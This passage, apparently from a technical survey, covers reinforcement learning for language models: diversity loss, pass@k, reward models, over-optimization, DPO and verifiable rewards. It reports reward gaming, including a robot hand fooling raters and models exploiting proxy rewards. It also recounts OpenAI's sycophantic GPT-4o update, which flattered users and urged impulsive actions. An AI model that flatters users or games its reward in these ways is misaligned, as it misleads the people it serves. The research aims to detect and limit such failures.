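| None | 48.6% | 92.8% | 100% |
| GRPO | 63.8% | 93.0% | 94.2% |
| DAPO | 64.4% | 91.2% | 91.1% |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| GTPO | 61.0% | 85.6% | 83.7% |

GTPO, another variant of GRPO, drove entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its accuracy was only about three points below GRPO's. Clip-Cov had one of the lowest final entropies and the highest accuracy. A model therefore does not need high entropy to be accurate on single attempts, and the failed entropy bonuses show that high entropy does not guarantee that accuracy.

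By the definition above, GTPO had a harmful collapse and GRPO did not, since GRPO lost some methods but no coverage. GTPO also had the lowest pass@64 and kept the fewest methods at 7 billion parameters. Average entropy therefore has some value as a warning, because GTPO drove it almost to zero and also reduced coverage the most.

The wider evidence is limited. Each training method had one run per model size, and two of the five accuracy benchmarks have only 30 problems, so the rankings could change by chance. Training methods that preserved more ways of solving problems tended to have higher pass@64, but this correlation is based on six results at one model size and five at the other. All the benchmarks were mathematical, so they are a weak test of how well models handle new kinds of problems.

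The experiment also included a failure that had little to do with variety. With Clip-Cov, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses ran to the length limit, and the share that gave a final answer in the required format fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Once nearly every attempt failed, the rewards gave the model almost no signal to recover from.

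### Counting distinct solutions

Grouping solutions by method depends on a judge. d'Aliberti and colleagues avoided this with ModeBench, a set of tasks with several correct solutions that a program can tell apart, such as coloring a graph or reaching a target number by arithmetic. They measured the probability that two correct attempts differ:

1 − Σ q²

where q is the share of correct attempts that use each solution. It is 0.5 for an even split between two solutions and 0.18 for a split of 90% and 10%.

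Training lowered this probability in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered three training methods and five kinds of task with a 3-billion-parameter model. On the Python tasks, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it solved as few as 22 in more than one way.

Leading commercial models show very little variety on these tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol made eight attempts at each of 128 graph-coloring problems. All 1,024 attempts were correct, but each set of eight contained only 1.16 different colorings on average. Even 500 attempts at a Python problem produced only one to four of several hundred possible solutions. This matters to someone who wants alternatives to choose from, but not to someone who needs only one valid coloring. Different colorings may also come from the same method.

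d'Aliberti and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the reward alone. Their method stores one example of each correct solution the model has found and keeps training on all of them equally, however rare they were. This raised both accuracy and variety at three model sizes. It can only preserve solutions that the model has found at least once.

### What to measure instead

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) proposes replacing average entropy with "effective entropy", which counts only the spread among verified correct attempts. This excludes variety among wrong answers, but checking the final answer can't show whether two correct attempts use different methods or the same method in different words.

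A better test is to sample many attempts at each of a fixed set of problems, including some unlike the training problems, before training and at several points during it. Pass@k at large k then shows whether coverage has shrunk. The trainer should also estimate how evenly the correct attempts are spread over distinct methods, using a program where possible and otherwise a judge whose decisions people have checked.

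Counting the distinct correct solutions in a sample can be misleading because the count also depends on the pass rate. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and divides its correct attempts evenly between two methods. Eight attempts then contain 0.67 distinct correct methods on average. If training raises the pass rate to 90% and shifts the split to 90% and 10%, the average rises to 1.53, even though the probability that two correct attempts use different methods has fallen from 0.5 to 0.18.

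Average entropy is still worth recording because it requires no extra attempts. A sudden change is a reason to check response lengths, the share of attempts that finish with an answer, and entropy on correct and wrong attempts separately. The first two would have revealed the failure of the Clip-Cov run.

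## Whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable

When training makes a model's attempts more alike, the model may solve more problems with one attempt at each but fewer with a hundred. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported this pattern in many trained models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at what they could already do but gives them no new reasoning abilities.

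### The case against new abilities

Yue and colleagues compare trained models with their base models using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models do better with one attempt, but the base models overtake them as k grows into the tens or hundreds. A base model also solves nearly all the problems that its trained version solves, and it assigns the trained model's solutions a fairly high probability. Yue and colleagues infer that training only makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already write, and that it loses some of those solutions during training.

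They tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, with k up to 128 or 1,024, and found the same pattern in programming and in questions about images. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In their own GRPO run on harder competition problems, the two measures moved in opposite directions:

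| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss is small at first and does not always occur. On MATH500, models trained with each of the six algorithms the group compared ended with a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4% to 97.4%, versus 96.2%).

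A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, by contrast, beat its base model at every k, which suggests that a model can learn new methods from text it would not have written itself. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods more closely by training the same base model on the same dataset, once with reinforcement learning and once with supervised training. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the reinforcement learning model scored 40.8% with one attempt and the supervised model scored 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the supervised model scored 66.9%, the base model 63.2% and the reinforcement learning model 55.2%.

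### How the curves cross

Suppose a benchmark has two problems. The base model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, the model solves A 95% of the time and B never. The average pass@k is then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 26% | 47.5% |
| 2 | 39.5% | 49.9% |
| 4 | 50.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 59.1% | 50% |
| 100 | 93.4% | 50% |

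The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, and worse for someone who can check a hundred.

If the trained model still solved B once in a thousand attempts, its pass@100 would be 54.8%, which is hard to tell from 50% on a real benchmark. At k = 1,000 it would reach 82%. A lower pass@100 therefore shows that some solutions have become rarer, but they may not have disappeared. The average can also fall when a model solves a new problem but loses several others. Deng and colleagues compared a base model, a distilled version and a version with further reinforcement learning on 60 AIME problems, with 640 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning did not raise pass@k, but in every pair of models, each solved at least one problem that the other did not. After each kind of training, the model therefore solved some new problems and failed some it had solved before.

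### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k usually counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts gives the right final answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that picked them at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model with more varied wrong answers could overtake its trained version partly by luck.

Yue and colleagues read solutions to check whether correct answers came from lucky guesses. They removed problems that were easy to guess, then examined the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to five of six, and the trained model to four of six. These samples are tiny, but the programming results support the finding, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

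Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, graded the reasoning on a larger scale. They counted an attempt as correct only if the final answer was right and a judge model also rated the reasoning correct, and they ran the judge several times on each solution. A 32-billion-parameter base model matched its trained version on final answers alone as k, the number of attempts per problem, increased. When the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every k up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on MATH500 and AMC23, where the base model found correctly reasoned solutions within a few attempts, and it had no advantage on Minerva.

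An outcome reward can improve reasoning even though it checks only the answer. Suppose a share p of the attempts reason soundly, that sound attempts reach the right answer with probability α, and that flawed ones do so with a lower probability β. In a large group, GRPO's average advantages are

sound: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

flawed: −p(α − β)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.2, α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, these come to +0.97 and −0.24. Sound reasoning becomes more common, but only if the model already produces some of it, so this part of the argument is compatible with what Yue and colleagues claim. The measured gap at 1,024 attempts is harder for them to explain. It depends on an 8-billion-parameter judge, though, and a judge that accepts a few flawed solutions makes more errors count as k grows.

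### How rare is too rare to count

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the base model can already produce every solution, however rarely. By that standard, no training adds abilities to any model, and this includes distillation. To make the claim that training adds nothing testable, Wu and colleagues call a problem accessible if the chance of solving it in one attempt exceeds a stated threshold, and they compare models with the same number of attempts.

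The evidence from probabilities is weak for a related reason. Yue and colleagues measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, on two AIME problems. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model would choose one decisive token only once in 10,000 attempts. That token adds 9.2 to the total negative log-probability but only 0.0092 to the average, so it raises the perplexity by less than 1%. A solution that the base model would almost never produce can therefore have nearly the same perplexity as one it produces often.

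Wu and colleagues applied their test to ProRL, a 2025 project from Nvidia whose authors argued that prolonged reinforcement learning makes some problems solvable that the base model misses even in extensive sampling. ProRL started from a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters. It combined GRPO with looser clipping, a KL penalty and regular resets of the reference model, to keep exploration going over a long run. Four of ProRL's authors also worked on the new test, so it was not a hostile one. Both models made 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 2,048 at each of the others:

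| Questions | Solved by both | Only after training | Only before training | Solved by neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 1,355 | 5 | 56 | 131 |
| Programming | 250 | 16 | 37 | 279 |
| Other | 795 | 15 | 70 | 395 |

A later version of ProRL gained 48 questions and lost 175. Some questions with very low pass rates will be counted as gained or lost by chance, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. The ratio of losses to gains was 11 to 1 in mathematics and 2.3 to 1 in programming, so some of the lost mathematics questions may previously have been answered by lucky guesses. Even in programming, however, losses outnumbered gains.

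The test also included hard graph-coloring puzzles. ProRL solved these in 96% of single attempts and the starting model in 12%, but both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL stayed ahead up to the largest number of attempts shown. Wu and colleagues suggest that ProRL had learned either to carry out several unreliable steps together or to write answers in the required format, although they had already corrected for many format errors.

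### Longer training and harder problems

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) object in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that studies like these test models on problems the base model already solves. In the mathematics part of the ProRL test, the starting model had solved 91% of the questions, leaving 136 unsolved. The objection explains only part of the result, because training added just 5 of those 136 and, outside mathematics, only 31 of the 705 left unsolved.

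Longer training alone does not seem to help either. Wu and colleagues followed a separate run for 300 steps. Pass@256 on OlympiadBench fell from 88.0% to 79.7%, and coverage on two other benchmarks rose midway but lost that gain by the end. *ProRL*'s measures to preserve variety may therefore matter as much as the length of its training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught the model to format its answers, while longer training modestly improved its reasoning. One model newly solved 29 grade-school problems after training, but the base model could already solve all of them within 64 attempts.

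The largest reported expansion of abilities comes from the curriculum in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, June 2026), which trained five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters in three rounds. In each round, the model first made 256 attempts at every training problem. It was then trained on 20 to 43 solutions that a stronger model had written for problems at the edge of the weaker model's ability, followed by GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Average pass@256 on three benchmarks rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The five starting models had left a total of 538 problems unsolved. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 they had solved before.

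This is weak evidence about what reinforcement learning can do alone. Each model received 60 to 103 worked solutions, and the study did not test a model that received the solutions without reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues would expect learning from a teacher to add new methods. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved no AIME 2024 problem in a single attempt, yet Wen and colleagues had found the same model strong enough to grade competition solutions. If the setup cut off its responses or misread its answers, some of the gains may have come from shorter or better-formatted responses. The paper also gives two figures for one model's single-attempt score on MATH500 after the curriculum, 63.9% and 46.1%.

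### Combining known skills

Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. The whole solution succeeds about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model succeeds 35% of the time. Each step has only become more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it practically never solved before. Whether this counts as a new ability depends on whether ability is measured by step or by problem.

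Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, using artificial functions on strings. To give an invented example, if f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, then g(f("cat")) is "ttac". The model first learned each function separately. Reinforcement learning on combinations of two functions then taught it to handle combinations it had not seen, including some of more than two functions. The skill also carried over to another task whose basic operations the model already knew. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

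Models appear to need practice at combining skills. Yuan and colleagues report in a summary of the work that reinforcement learning on single functions improved those functions but not their combination. This helps explain why models in *OMEGA* (2025), which practiced mathematical skills one at a time, mostly failed on problems that needed two together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same difference with data structures such as search trees and heaps.

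To gain new abilities from reinforcement learning, a model also needs the right prior skills. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a model that already had the component skills increased its lead over its starting version as the number of attempts per problem rose to 512. A model that had instead memorized the combined task in supervised training only became more reliable, and its starting version caught up within 32 attempts. *Select and Improve* (2026) taught models to reason forward from the given facts, backward from the goal, or both. Reinforcement learning helped a model taught both strategies choose between them, but a model taught only one did not discover the other.

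Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) ran the cleanest test, in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They pretrained a small model from scratch on a puzzle with known rules, so they knew exactly what it had seen. Each rule replaces a short string with one symbol. For example, "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", so "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a". The model had to reduce a long string to a given symbol within 256 tokens, and the harder problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within that limit. On the two hardest levels, the pretrained model solved none of 32 problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, the model solved problems at these levels within 16 attempts.

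The model had learned shortcuts that merge several rules, such as turning "bae" directly into "a". These began to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training and outnumbered the basic steps by about round 12,500. The reward checked only the format and the final symbol, so invalid shortcuts could have earned it, but GRPO kept invalid shortcuts rare because they were more common in failed attempts. A model that copied its own successful attempts improved faster at first, then leveled off and kept many invalid steps. The shortcuts never became common if the model had seen few chains of consecutive reductions in pretraining, even when the number of single reductions was the same.

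The researchers repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on simplifying logic circuits. The starting model rarely solved the over-length problems even in 1,024 attempts. With 16 attempts, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 problems at each of four difficulty levels. In seven of nine test circuits, it also correctly applied a simplification that it had never been shown or needed in training.

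These experiments show that reinforcement learning can go beyond what the base model solves in practice. The token limit exaggerates the result, because the pretrained model might have solved some of the problems step by step with more tokens. The model also built the new procedures from operations it had learned in pretraining. A reasonable standard is to call an ability new if the trained model applies it to unfamiliar problems that the base model fails to solve in a stated, generous number of attempts. By that standard, reinforcement learning can add abilities, but most of the gains measured in open models so far are gains in reliability.

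### Results that nobody had found before

The open models in these studies are much weaker than the systems now doing research mathematics. The Decoder reported in May 2026 (*OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*) that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model could not have copied the disproof from its training data because nobody had written one, so a trained system can go beyond what people already know.

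A proof's novelty does not settle the dispute about reinforcement learning, because a result can be new to mathematicians and still be one that the base model would write once in a billion attempts. Suppose pretraining gives a proof a probability of one in a billion, reinforcement learning raises it to one in 10,000, and the system makes 10,000 attempts. It then has a 63% chance of finding the proof. Without reinforcement learning, a search of 10,000 attempts would succeed about once in 100,000 searches. Without the search, a single attempt by the trained model would succeed once in 10,000 times. The contributions of pretraining, reinforcement learning and search depend on one another, and a reader cannot infer the size of any of them from the finished proof.

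An experiment could test whether training adds abilities or makes existing ones reliable by comparing the base model, a version trained by reinforcement learning, and a version trained with similar computation on its own successful attempts. A fourth version, trained on a teacher's solutions, would show what outside knowledge adds. All four would need the same tools, token limit and search procedure, and each should run with and without the search. The problems should date from after pretraining and differ from those used in training, and a proof checker should verify every step so that lucky answers don't count. The researchers would report the number of successes on each problem instead of an average.

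The main obstacle is the number of attempts needed, since 100,000 attempts at a single problem, at 23,000 tokens each, come to 2.3 billion tokens. Measuring the success rate in stages would take fewer attempts. If the base model proves a key lemma in one attempt out of 1,000, and completes the proof from there in one out of 1,000, its chance of success by that route is about one in a million. Estimating this takes several thousand attempts at each stage, whereas measuring it directly would take millions.

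## Rewards learned from human preferences

A proof checker can confirm a new result, but no program can check whether a condolence letter is tactful or advice is wise. For tasks like these, trainers fit a reward model to people's judgments, but training a language model to score well on it does not always produce the behavior people want.

### A wrong score, a badly learned score and a wrong lesson

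Even a reward model that predicts human ratings perfectly can reward the wrong behavior, because the ratings themselves can be wrong. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a robotic hand that was supposed to learn to grasp an object. The raters saw only two-dimensional images, so the hand learned to move between the camera and the object, where it looked as if it were grasping.

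In other cases the raters judge well, but the reward model learns their judgments badly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a reward model trained on comparisons in which the longer answer was always better. The model may then give higher scores to longer answers without limit, and so reward rambling that no rater would approve.

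Finally, a policy can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that was rewarded for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, it could follow an expert bot that visited them in that order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too, despite repeated penalties. In a second experiment, agents gathered apples and picked up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step games fixed this without changing the reward.

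A trainer can often tell these failures apart by having careful raters and the reward model score the bad behavior again. If the raters approve of it, their ratings are the problem. If they disapprove but the reward model scores it highly, the reward model has learned their judgments badly. If both score it low, as with the agent that followed the wrong bot, the policy has generalized wrongly from its training.

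### From comparisons to a score

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to grade each on a scale. The usual way to turn their choices into scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores predict an even split. If A's score is higher by 1, the predicted share of raters choosing A is 73%. It rises to 88% for a gap of 2 and 95% for a gap of 3. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change them.

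The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that gives a single number. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write the training loss for one comparison as

log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

Suppose the model scores A one point above B. The loss is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Each comparison pushes the gap towards the rater's choice, with a strength equal to the probability the model gave to the other choice, which is 0.27 if the rater chose A and 0.73 if the rater chose B. If 73 of 100 raters choose A, the pushes cancel (73 × 0.27 = 27 × 0.73) and the gap stays at 1.

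The reward gap between responses A and B measures how consistently raters choose A, which may differ from how much better A is. If every rater finds A very slightly better, no choices of B offset the choices of A, so training keeps widening the gap.

### What the formula assumes about raters

The formula assigns each response one score for all raters and treats any disagreement as random error. Casper and colleagues cite three projects in which raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63% to 77% of the time. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness and some from real differences in what people want. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so the learned reward favors what the majority prefers.

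Comparisons also lose information about how much better one response is than the other. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value response A at 1. They value response B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, when they overlook its merits. B's average value is 4, but A gets the higher score because it wins 60% of the comparisons.

With more than two options, even the majority may not get its first choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) points out that standard training on preferences behaves like a Borda count, a voting rule that favors the option with the highest average share of wins. Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 70% and gets the top score. If the trainer leaves C out of the data,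 A wins, so the result depends on which responses are included.

Scores cannot represent preferences that form a cycle. If one rater ranks three responses A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B, then two thirds of the raters prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A cannot score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, so the best fit gives all three the same score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that a reward model can represent preferences only if they contain no such cycle, and that under mild assumptions a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows.

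It is less clear how much cycles matter in practice, since a cycle among nearly equal responses does little harm. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built circular sets from existing preference data and showed that a more general model could fit them. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a circular component to an ordinary reward model, which raised a small model's score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 1.23%. But that test has known right answers, so circular preferences would rarely show up in it.

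The assumption that approval reflects quality seems more worrying. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which people checking model-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors, even with unlimited time.

### Why the reward keeps rising while quality falls

Over-optimization is training against a proxy reward past the point where the true quality starts to fall. Measuring it directly would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

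The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

R = d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, quality peaks at 1.8 when d is about 4.5, a divergence of 20 nats. It is back at its starting level when d is about 12, or 148 nats.

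For choosing the best of n responses, which needs no training, the formula was d(α − βd). Gao and colleagues chose it using data for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from the training and peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

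Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two scores to two effects. The first is selection on noise. If the proxy equals true quality plus an independent error with the same variance, choosing responses with high proxy scores selects equally for quality and for error, so only half of the apparent gain is real. Well-behaved errors like these would still never make quality fall. They attribute the decline mainly to the second effect, in which the policy moves towards responses unlike any in the comparisons, where the link between proxy and quality weakens or breaks. Pan and colleagues make the same point about text in general, arguing that a reward model is trained on only a tiny fraction of possible responses and has to extrapolate further as the policy changes.

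The natural remedy is to collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. If the constants stayed the same in every round, splitting training into k rounds would add βd log k to the final quality. Gao and colleagues derived this gain but did not test it.

They also found no clean rule for how the amount of data changes the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows in proportion to

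√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of n draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would then raise the gain by only 41%. Each doubling of the data would justify just 0.7 nats of additional divergence.

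Aouad and colleagues tested this by having a 70-billion-parameter reward model label up to 300,000 pairs and training proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality, plain log M explained 99.0% and √M only 80.3%. The data are therefore stronger evidence for very slow growth than for the exact formula. The theory also treats the qualities of different responses as independent, so a comparison gives no information about responses outside the data, whereas real reward models do generalize. In the experiments, they selected and reweighted responses from a fixed model, without training a policy or using human labels.

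### What the KL penalty can and cannot do

Many systems limit over-optimization with a KL penalty, the cost for moving away from a reference model. If β is now the size of the penalty, the policy that maximizes reward minus penalty is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

so each response y keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward.

Suppose the reference model writes a nonsensical response once in a million attempts, and the reward model overrates it by 5 points. With β = 1, the overrating multiplies the response's probability by about 148, so it is still very rare. The penalty keeps the policy near text on which the reward model is fairly reliable. Casper and colleagues note that without a penalty, language models trained this way often learn to write nonsense.

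The KL penalty is less effective against reward-model errors about common responses, because it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model and not whether the move was good. Suppose the reference model flatters the user in 10% of its replies, and the reward model scores flattery one point above honesty. The share of flattering replies rises to 23% at β = 1, to 45% at β = 0.5 and to more than 99.9% at β = 0.1. A larger penalty makes the increase smaller but never turns it into a decrease. Even a policy that flattered in every reply would have a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats from the reference model, compared with 5.9 nats for choosing the best of 1,000 responses.

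In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Such experiments treat the gold model as right by definition, so they can't show what happens when the people who supply the judgments reward the wrong thing. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update that finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

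The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and notes that users' feedback sometimes favors agreeable answers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

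A modest change in weights can reverse which reply scores higher under a mixed reward. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. With weights of 80% and 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.4 points, but with weights of 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

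OpenAI's standard tests looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the favorable results and launched the model. By Sunday, April 27, the model's sycophancy was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

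The user trial could hardly have caught the problem because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, much the same kind of evidence the new reward was based on. Casper and colleagues had warned in 2023 that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, the two tend to fail together. OpenAI has since said it will test for sycophancy before launches and let behavioral problems block a release even when user trials look good.

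### Training on comparisons directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, does without a separate reward model. It turns the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty around, so that the policy itself implies a reward:

r(y) = β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + c

The constant c depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when comparing two responses. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss lets the trainer minimize the loss on a set of comparisons without sampling new responses. Suppose β is 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one. The implied reward gap is 0.1 × log 4 = 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% probability that the chosen response is preferred. A gap of 1 would require the ratio between the two probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000.

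DPO keeps every assumption about raters, including the single score per response, and it also over-optimizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length did not solve the problem. Pan and colleagues add that a fixed set of comparisons can't adapt as the model's outputs change.

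The implied reward also appears to solve credit assignment. The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so the reward splits into one term per token:

β log( π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) )

If the policy were optimal under the penalty, each term would equal that token's advantage in the penalized problem. But the comparisons constrain only the total for each response, and many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit them equally well. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, all with the same weight. These pushes cancel exactly where the two responses begin with the same words. After the responses diverge, a harmless phrase in the rejected response gets the same push as the mistake that made it lose the comparison.

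### Do test scores predict training results?

Trainers want to know how good a reward model is before they train a language model with it. In RewardBench 2, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four for most of the 1,865 prompts, so guessing scores 25%. Five parts of the benchmark cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. A sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, and tests whether the model favors one right answer too strongly over another. The best model in the paper scored 84.1% on average, but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

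The scores are a good guide to how well a reward model chooses among finished responses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks, and the models' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their results on this task.

They are a poor guide for training. In PPO runs with 17 reward models, those that scored anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% on RewardBench 2 produced about equally good policies, provided that they came from the same family of models as the policy and had seen similar prompts. Reward models from another family did much worse, including some with top scores. Other studies agree that the link is weak:

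| Study | What it compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) | Top models' scores on the first RewardBench and training results | Negative correlation |
| Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* | Accuracy of 13 reward models and gains of four language models | Correlation below 0.4, sometimes negative |
| *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) | Rankings from three benchmarks and from PPO | Correlations of 0.03, 0.14 and 0.37 |

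The last set of figures is consistent with a ranking of only six reward models, so chance could account for much of it.

The difference arises partly because picking the best of 16 responses stays close to what the model already writes, while training moves the model away from it. Shang and colleagues add that accuracy weights all errors equally, even though a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the response or if the response scores below the policy's average.

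Reward errors can even help training. In one simulation, the best response earned 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. When the mediocre response was much more common at the start, the policy settled on it and stalled. When the researchers wrongly scored that response −1, the policy went straight to the best one. A measure that did not penalize harmless errors usually predicted training results better, but its correlation with them was still below 0.4.

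*R-Align* (2026) shows that a judge model's test scores can be misleading. It used two judge models with similar scores on three benchmarks to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed across general questions, science, code and instruction following. Only separate tests of the policy during training revealed the difference. Malik and colleagues advise trainers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy and prompts instead of using the finished model.

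## Rewards from answer checks and rubrics

When a program can check the result of a task, the trainer can use that check as the reward and doesn't need a reward model or human comparisons. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

In mathematics, a program extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the reference answer. For code, the program runs tests, and for formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step. A response that passes gets a reward of 1 and any other gets 0.

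In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, showed how much such a simple reward can achieve. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues, 2026) credits reinforcement learning alone with bringing out the reasoning that such models write before they answer. Checking the answer can therefore also train the steps that lead to it.

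DeepSeek used fixed rules because they are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) call that choice sound but also document how often automatic checks go wrong.

### The check and the goal

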